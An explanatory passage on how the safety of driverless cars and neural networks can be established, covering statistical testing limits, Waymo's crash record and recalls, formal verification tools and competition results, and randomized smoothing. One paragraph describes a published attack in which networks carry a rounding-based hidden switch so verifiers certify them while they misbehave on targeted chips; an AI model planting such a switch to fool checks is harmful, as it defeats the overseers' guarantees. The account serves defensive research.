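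Redundancy would make a low failure rate easier to establish if the redundant versions failed independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of failure in an hour is then about $10^{-8}$, although testers only had to show a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per input for each version. If the failures may be correlated, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would produce. Proving that shared failures are rare enough requires observing the combined system for as long as testing a single program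 to the same failure rate would take.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers on software dependability in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year from a different direction. They asked how long a system that has run for a time $t$ without failing should be expected to keep running. If an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates, the chance that it survives a further time $s$ is

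$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run without failure for a year, or even a thousand years, has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as careful development and a good record with similar products, and judged that it could raise confidence somewhat, but not by the several powers of ten needed.

### How much this helps the case for proof

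These results give advocates of proof a strong argument. If testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$, and a worst-case guarantee can rule out a failure altogether, then proof seems to be the only right kind of evidence.

A proof's assumptions are themselves uncertain. For a proof to support a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour on the road, its assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers must hold to about that standard too, and engineers learn about brakes and sensors mostly by testing them. The specification or the software that checked the proof may also be wrong. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of any of these errors, the remaining doubt is far larger than one in a billion. Butler and Finelli wrote that, at such low failure rates, experiments cannot show whether formal verification produces more reliable software than redundancy, so the choice between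 them has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

Their results therefore rule out one kind of evidence without establishing another. Proof still has an advantage because it can remove the need to test for mistakes in the software itself. The remaining tests can then be much narrower, such as measuring how long a brake takes to respond rather than how a whole car behaves in traffic.

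### Starting with some confidence

The 3/p rule ignores anything known about the system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include earlier evidence, such as a record of careful development or a proof about one component. The usual Bayesian method requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend so many detailed judgments. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some low value $\varepsilon$. It then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with that confidence leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

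When a test ends without failures, the most pessimistic distribution puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above the rate $p$ that the assessor wants to rule out. Working through Bayes' rule, the number of trials needed for a final confidence $c$ is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

If $p$ is the American road death rate and the assessor is 90% sure in advance that the cars are a hundred times safer than that, the formula gives 69 million miles for 95% confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares that figure with RAND's 275 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

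The saving depends heavily on that condition. An assessor who begins 50% sure needs 273 million miles, about as many as with no prior evidence, and one who begins 10% sure needs 476 million. An assessor who begins 95% sure needs no testing. For the aviation target, even 90% prior confidence leaves about 750 million hours of testing, or 85,000 years for one unit. So the method can make some long tests practical, but the aviation test remains infeasible. The method also requires the assessor to state the prior belief openly, so critics can ask what justifies it.

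Deaths during the test increase the number of miles the conservative method requires. In an example with 43 deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* found that it needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. A nearly perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so each death greatly reduces the assessor's confidence that the car is nearly perfect.

These calculations all assume that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by giving the system a separate chance of failing when it has just failed. If each failure has a 90% chance of leading straight to another, failures come in runs of about ten, and new runs start only a tenth as often as the average failure rate suggests. A long stretch without failure is then much weaker evidence, and the 3/p rule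 becomes roughly 30/p. Perception networks can be expected to make errors in runs, because successive camera images look almost identical.

### Simulating rare events

A computer can run many cars at once, faster than real time, and crash them without hurting anybody. Speed alone is not enough, since ordinary simulation has to obey the 3/p rule too. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions common and then correcting for having done so. If $f(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ on real roads and $g(x)$ its probability in the simulation, then

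$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf 1\{x \text{ causes failure}\}\;\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\;g(x)$$

The fraction $f(x)/g(x)$ is the weight given to each failure. If the simulation produced a situation a thousand times as often as it occurs in reality, a failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of one car following another on a motorway, the driver ahead brakes violently in one encounter out of 10,000. The following car hits it in 2% of those cases and never otherwise, so the true crash rate is two per million encounters. An ordinary simulation would need 1.5 million runs to produce three crashes on average. If half the runs include violent braking instead, 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 10{,}000$, which matches the true rate of two per million.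 Its random error is about 10% because it is based on about 100 crashes.

Another technique, *splitting*, divides a rare event into steps. The simulator finds runs in which the gap becomes short, restarts many copies from those moments, and measures how often the gap shrinks further. If each of three steps has a chance of one in a hundred, the whole event has a chance of one in a million, yet each step is easy to observe. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a simulator trained to concentrate on dangerous moments could speed up the evaluation of driverless cars by 1,000 to 100,000 times.

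But the estimate above depends on numbers that do not come from the simulation. If violent braking really happens once in 2,000 encounters, the estimate is five times too low, and running the simulation for longer will only make the wrong figure more precise. The estimate will also be wrong if the simulated tyres grip better than real ones. Bensalem and colleagues warn that photorealistic images are not necessarily realistic, since a network may react to differences that people cannot see. Weighting the results cannot correct for situations that the simulator never produces. Checking the simulated crash rate directly against reality would require driving the billions of miles that the simulation was meant to avoid. In practice engineers check the parts, such as the braking model, so simulation has much the same weakness as proof. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for estimating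 how often they happen, because testers can replay a simulated crash on a track to see whether it was real.

### A statistical target for neural networks

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for statistical rather than deterministic guarantees about AI systems in open environments. They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice because these environments are too uncertain. They also point out that conventional software might be perfect, but failures in neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to believe that of them.

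Their proposal is based on the failure rate defined earlier, which safety engineers call the *probability of failure on demand*. Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity the *generalisation error*, the error on cases outside the training data, so engineers can treat an ordinary test of a network as a reliability test. If a network classifies 3,000 new images without a mistake, they can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one image in a thousand. They don't need to know whether the remaining errors come from too little training, a poor network design or disagreement about the right labels.

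Each kind of image must be as common in the test set as it is in use. A hospital might assemble a test set in which half the patients are ill, to get enough ill patients, and the error rate on that set could be very different from the rate in the clinic. An error rate per image is also a poor guide to the number of harmful errors per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second and misreads one in a thousand makes 36 mistakes an hour. Most may be harmless because the next image corrects them, but the per-image rate can't show how many are.

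A network alone is unlikely to be good enough, so Bensalem and colleagues add a monitor that accepts or rejects each of its decisions. Engineers record how the network responded internally to known cases, group similar responses, and draw a box around each group. A box is good if the network was right in those cases and bad if it was wrong. The monitor accepts decisions that fall in good boxes and rejects those in bad ones. One bound covers how often the network errs within a given box, and a second covers how often a future case falls within any box. Together they should give a statistical guarantee for the monitored network in its real operating conditions. Bensalem and colleagues leave the derivation of the combined bound to future work, so the method is unfinished.

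By the 3/p rule, a box with 1,000 new test cases and no errors supports an error rate below 0.3%, but a box with only 30 error-free cases supports a bound of about 10%. Test cases accumulate slowly in boxes for unusual situations, where a guarantee often matters most. A monitor strict enough to reject all such situations would keep the network safe but leave it of little use. Still, a modest bound that engineers can establish is more useful than an unverifiable target of $10^{-9}$.

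### The record of 271 million driverless miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record of driving without a person at the wheel. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

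| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, which has little effect because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving. The intervals cover only random variation in the counts, not errors in the comparison.

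Waymo's researchers base the comparison on police records of passenger vehicle crashes on the same kinds of road, excluding motorways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by all vehicles' mileage would understate how often human drivers crash. They also adjust the injury figures for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

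Waymo's reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Its injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix because human drivers crash more than three times as often in San Francisco. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

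A peer-reviewed paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles. In Waymo's summary, injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians and by 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%. Later reductions in serious-injury crashes were 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million. There are so few of these crashes that one more or one fewer changes the percentage noticeably, so the rise is weak evidence that the cars improved.

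Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo's own account partly supports this, because the company classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks it "unknown" if no report has arrived. Three more serious crashes would double the count and lower the reduction to 90%. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night, and it compares Waymo with all drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars.

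None of these objections seems large enough to explain the difference in injuries, because the estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars. Anyone can recalculate the crash comparisons from public files, although Waymo's employees did most of the published research.

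The record on deaths is still inconclusive. Waymo's fleet has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths. Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona, and in both another road user ran into the Waymo. Two deaths in 271 million miles give an upper limit of about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly double the 2013 national rate. Counting only deaths caused by the car would give a lower limit, but nobody has a comparable figure for human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge.

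The record falls even further short of aviation's standard. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even if a kind of accident has never happened to any Waymo car, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit on its rate of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, some 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft.

### Failures that the average hides

A self-driving car can have a low average failure rate and still fail very often in one particular situation. If a situation arises in one of every 100,000 encounters and the car gets it wrong half the time, it adds only five failures per million encounters to the average. Several of Waymo's recalls concerned failures of this kind. In the United States, a manufacturer has to recall vehicles with a safety defect even when the fix is a wireless software update.

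The miles driven by a fleet are not independent trials, because every car runs the same program. For example, on 11 December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where it would go. Waymo recalled the software of 444 cars. In 2024 the company recalled 672 cars after one drove into a utility pole in an alley. In May 2025 it recalled the older software of 1,212 cars, because cars running it had hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and 2024.

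The December 2025 recall of more than 3,000 Waymo cars concerned how they responded to stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed a bus 19 times in one school year.

Nobody was injured in the collisions with barriers or in the reported bus incidents, so neither problem showed up in Waymo's injury rates. Federal investigators, bystanders' videos and cameras on buses revealed them. The total number of injuries stayed low throughout, and that is arguably what matters most to public health. But a parent in Austin would also want to know about the buses, and a regulator who looked only at injuries would not have detected that problem until a child was hurt.

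### When the software changes

Every calculation so far has assumed that the system in use is the same as the one tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that testing supports a reliability claim only if all of it uses the same version of the software. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions. The company defends this as normal practice in road safety research, which often pools several manufacturers' braking systems to measure the effect of a technology. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what Waymo's service has done for road safety so far, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to release next month's version.

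Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If the company released a new version every month and discarded the evidence from earlier versions, each version would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. If it had no serious-injury crashes in those miles, the company could conclude that its rate was below 0.17 per million miles, only slightly under the human rate of 0.21. Driving 275 million miles with one version would take well over a year, during which the company could not fix any fault it found.

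Discarding all earlier test evidence after an update is too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Conservative Bayesian inference instead uses the old version's record as prior confidence in the new one. This requires an argument that the new version is unlikely to be worse, and Waymo assesses each release before using it, partly through simulation. Engineers can often trace which functions a repair to a conventional program affects, but retraining a neural network may change millions of its parameters at once, so a correction for school buses could also alter how the car treats cyclists. The correction may not even work. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses five more times in November 2025, after the company had updated its software to prevent this.

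## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

A proof, like a test drive, covers only one version of a network, but a computer can attempt the proof again on the next version without more test driving. The simplest proofs cover only what the network computes from a given input, and leave out the car, the road and the passage of time.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the task as follows. Given a network $f$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ on its outputs, decide whether

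$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

In words, every input that meets $P$ must produce an output that meets $Q$. If the property is false, the verifier should find a *counterexample*, an input that meets $P$ but whose output does not meet $Q$.

The oldest test case in the field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here $P$ is a list of ranges for the five measurements and $Q$ is a comparison of the five scores. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote these properties, and a pilot could judge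 whether they make sense by reading them.

For images, nobody can write $P$ that way, because no list of ranges for thousands of colour values picks out the pictures of dogs. Researchers usually start from one image $x^*$ with a known label $y$ and check *local robustness*, which means that no small change to the image alters the label:

$$\|x - x^*\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_y(x) \ge f_i(x)\ \text{ for every other label } i$$

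The left side is the condition that no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 2/255$ lets each one change by up to two steps. Even for a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of permitted images has more than a thousand digits, so nobody can test them one by one.

### A proof about two neurons

Most networks that verifiers can handle combine weighted sums with a simple function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a network with one input and two neurons,

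$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

and suppose the task is to prove that $f(x) \le 0.6$ for every $x$ from −1 to 1. A sketch would settle it. The function stays at zero until $x = 0$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and falls back to zero at $x = 1$. But nobody can sketch a function of 3,072 inputs, so verifiers calculate limits on each neuron's output and carry them through the network layer by layer. This is *bound propagation*.

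The version that needs the least computation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so $f$ can be at most $1 - 2 \times 0 = 1$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it is calculated as if the neurons had separate inputs. The first neuron reaches 1 only at $x = 1$, where the second is 0.5.

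A *linear relaxation* keeps track of the shared input by bounding each neuron with a straight line. The first neuron lies below the line that joins its end points. The second lies above any line through its kink with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) \ge a\,(x-0.5)$$

Together these give $f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 2a(x-0.5)$. The verifier can choose $a$, and the best choice is $a = \tfrac14$, which cancels $x$ and leaves a bound of 0.75. This is better than 1 but still above 0.6, so a tool that stopped here would have to return "unknown" even though the property is true.

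Splitting the problem at $x = 0$ solves this. On the left half, both neurons output zero, so $f = 0$. On the right half, the first neuron outputs exactly $x$, and a slope of $a = \tfrac12$ gives $f(x) \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. So $f$ stays below 0.6 on both halves, which proves the property for the whole range.

*Branch and bound* tools alternate between bounding and splitting. They split wherever the bounds are too loose, and stop when they have proved the claim on every piece or found a counterexample. If the claim had been $f(x) \le 0.4$, the search would have ended with a counterexample such as $x = 0.5$. Once splitting has fixed the state of every ReLU neuron, the tool no longer needs to approximate, so with exact arithmetic and unlimited time the method is complete as well as sound.

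### Why the time can explode

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations of these states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Usually many neurons stay in one state for all the permitted inputs, and a verifier with good bounds can rule out most combinations without examining each one. But in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

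A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. Let inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose the puzzle requires "A or B or not C". A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if this requirement fails and 0 if it holds. The full network has one such neuron per requirement, plus a few that detect inputs other than 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly if some input passes all these checks.

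Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 inputs, to test verifiers on questions whose answers he knew. In 2026, four tools got all 100 right. Verifiers can therefore solve some questions of this size, but because the general problem is NP-complete, nobody can promise in advance how long a new one will take.

Proving a property is also harder than refuting it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, whereas a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

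### How far the tools have come

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In the latest one, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the main part, the "regular track", had 24 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

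Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The heavy penalty is appropriate because a verifier that is occasionally wrong is of little use to someone who wants a guarantee.

The regular track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It runs the techniques from the two-neuron example on a graphics processor. The α refers to adjustable slopes like $a$, and the β to a way of including the splits in the bounds. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote largely with an AI, came second with 3,108.

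SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation with optimised slopes, but never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The two were much closer on counterexamples, finding 1,007 and 1,182 respectively, so the more sophisticated techniques in a modern verifier matter mainly for proofs.

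Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become faster. When researchers first verified them, the problems took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186 problems. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

### What a score of 94% does not mean

"Settled" problems include those where the property was disproved, and more than a third of the winner's answers were counterexamples. One set of 1,080 problems about a tiny sentence classifier makes up almost a third of the regular track, so the totals depend heavily on it.

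Participants help choose the problems, which are not a random sample of the networks people use. Researchers propose problems that tools have some hope of finishing within the limits, and a set enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. Proposers often shrink a network first. For example, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of a well-known object detector design with a much smaller one. Several proposers also made their sets harder by removing images that a simple method could already verify. Because the problems are selected in these ways, the 94% rate can't be assumed to hold for a network taken from a car.

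The results of α,β-CROWN on some individual sets are more informative:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
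| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the last row, what a network contains and how far its input may vary affect the difficulty of a proof at least as much as the network's size does. In the two-neuron example, the proof was impossible over the full range of $x$ but easy over a range half as wide.

Architecture affects how hard a network is to verify. Vision transformers are difficult because they process an image in patches and repeatedly calculate how much each patch should influence the others, using multiplications and exponentials that straight lines approximate poorly. The α,β-CROWN team's two transformers had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, compared with at least 86 million in the original vision transformers. They label only about 60% of test images correctly, and each colour value could change by only one step. Even so, the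 winning tool left 77 of 200 problems unsettled.

The moving camera shows how narrow a proved property can be. The networks recognise objects in a room, and the property is that the label stays the same while the camera moves slightly. For movement along a line, the proposal's example is a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that range, covering one metre would take 50,000 proofs for one object and one direction of movement. The six counterexamples may be images that no camera position would produce, because the verifier receives a lowest and a highest value for each pixel and checks every combination within those limits.

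A similar problem affects the sentence classifier, whose two versions deal with questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proposers draw a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, and the verifier checks the whole box. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, a mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues call the "embedding gap". A counterexample may therefore be meaningless, though a proof still covers all the rewordings in the box.

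No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign set, which is arguably the closest to what a driver cares about. The networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1 to save computation, recognise between 82% and 96% of German signs. α,β-CROWN found small changes that altered the label in 36 of 45 cases, and the other nine have been neither proved nor disproved.

In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and reached a compatible conclusion. The persistent gaps they list include difficulty scaling to large, complex models and limited real-world validation.

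### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result. Penalties ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Most of these were probably not for false proofs, because missing and invalid counterexamples are also penalized. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling, and its developer describes its proofs as high-confidence but unsound.

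False proofs are hard to notice because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, and otherwise the claimed proof stands. On the 200 transformer problems, the tool ACT reported a proof for every one, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it received ten penalties on others. The transformer problems can't be used to show that its proofs are false, because their proposers removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample. The proposers warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

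This has happened before on the same networks. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that a rival team found the competition version of the tool Marabou to be unsound on the transformer problems. Marabou passed part of the work to a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample was possible where one should have existed.

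Partly for this reason, the organisers now include problems in which the proposers deliberately hid counterexamples. On one set of 60 such problems, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received its only penalty. PyRAT found seven counterexamples, and NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

### The proof and the chip

A verifier can be free of bugs and still prove the wrong thing. Proofs usually concern a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so

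$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

The result depends on the order of the operations, and graphics processors may change that order from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack by building networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and behave differently as a result. A sum like the one above can serve as a hidden switch, since it equals 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on some chips. The verifier analyzes the network in exact arithmetic, where the switch never flips, and certifies it as robust. On the targeted computer, the same network can mislabel most inputs. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

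How much rounding matters depends on who supplied the network. A buyer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier cannot rule out a planted fault this way. With an honest supplier, rounding should matter mainly when two labels have almost equal scores. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds such cases by searching for rounded inputs that break supposedly proved properties.

A manufacturer that runs one frozen network on one type of chip could fix the order of operations or use whole-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues consider a proof about the deployed network possible with whole numbers. General software verification tools could in principle examine the actual code, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools scale poorly to neural network programs. Converting a network into the file format that verifiers read can also introduce errors, because developers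 do much of the conversion by hand and nobody proves it correct.

To allow for rounding, the competition until 2026 accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now check inputs against the exact limits. If a counterexample works only with a tolerance of 0.0001 in the output, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the organisers no longer penalise a rival's proof because of it.

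### Proofs that others can check

Instead of trusting the verifier, a user can have it output its proof and check that proof with a much smaller program. For the two-neuron network, the proof would consist of the split at $x = 0$ and the slope $a = \tfrac12$ for the right half. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole range and that the arithmetic gives at most 0.6. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split or the slope, so bugs in that search can't produce a false guarantee.

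Marabou can produce such proofs for several types of network. Its first checker used rounded arithmetic, so some of the original doubt remains. Researchers then built a slower second checker that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a language in which they can prove that the checker itself is correct. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. So for now, most of the 1,982 properties that the winner proved rest on trust in the tool and on the absence of a known counterexample.

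### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Verification is easier if engineers plan for it during training. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on example images. *Certified training* also uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the error within a distance $\epsilon$ of each image, and reduces that bound. It usually relies on the fast interval method that gave a bound of 1 in the two-neuron example. This training produces a network for which even crude bounds are tight enough for verification.

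Making a network easier to verify lowers its accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with current methods and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of thumbnails in ten categories, such as ships and frogs, and TinyImageNet consists of slightly larger images in 200 categories.

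| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

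Good ordinary networks label more than 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Protecting a network against changes of two steps lowers that accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the verifier finds a proof for only about two images in three. With protection against changes of eight steps, which most people would still barely notice, the network is wrong on more than 40% of unaltered images, which is too many for use in a car.

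Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. These timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, proved robustness is 60.3% for the wide network and 66.0% for the standard one. But if all the timed-out cases were robust, the figures could be as high as 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, so it is not known which is more robust.

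Tuning α,β-CROWN might avoid some of the timeouts. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), a related study, describes careful tuning as crucial for strong results, but its experiments used the standard settings to avoid favouring one training method over another. Kaulen used the standard settings for the competition networks too.

### Voting over noisy copies

All these methods have to follow the calculation through the network, but *randomized smoothing* needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size and design. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them all, and returns the most common label.

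Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network gives one label to noisy copies with a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then the vote cannot change as long as the original image moves by less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. An attacker could use this whole distance on a single colour value, or spread it evenly over the 3,072 values of a thumbnail, which comes to about 2.7 steps out of 255 for each.

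The formula assumes the worst possible network. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shift changes the most labels if all the copies with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of movement. If those copies make up 1% of the cloud, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so the cloud has to move that far before half of it has crossed and the vote is tied.

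The system has to estimate $p$. A small first batch of copies determines the label. By the 3/p rule, 300 further copies that all receive this label then support $p \ge 0.99$ with 95% confidence. The result covers every change within the radius, as a worst-case guarantee does, but it is also statistical, because an unlucky batch of noise can produce a false certificate. Unlike road tests, these trials are independent, because a computer draws the noise. More copies raise the confidence but extend the radius only slowly. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only 0.95.

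Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied the method to a full-size classifier that sorts ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories, a much harder problem than CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, the answer was both correct and certified for 49% of the images.

The guarantee covers only the vote, so someone who certifies the vote and then installs the bare network to save time has no guarantee. Voting also takes a lot of computation. Even with only 300 copies per image, a camera that takes ten images a second would need 3,000 runs of the network every second. Stronger noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls here as well. Because the radius measures change in colour values, moving a picture sideways by one pixel can exceed it, although no viewer would notice.

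### Robust is not the same as right

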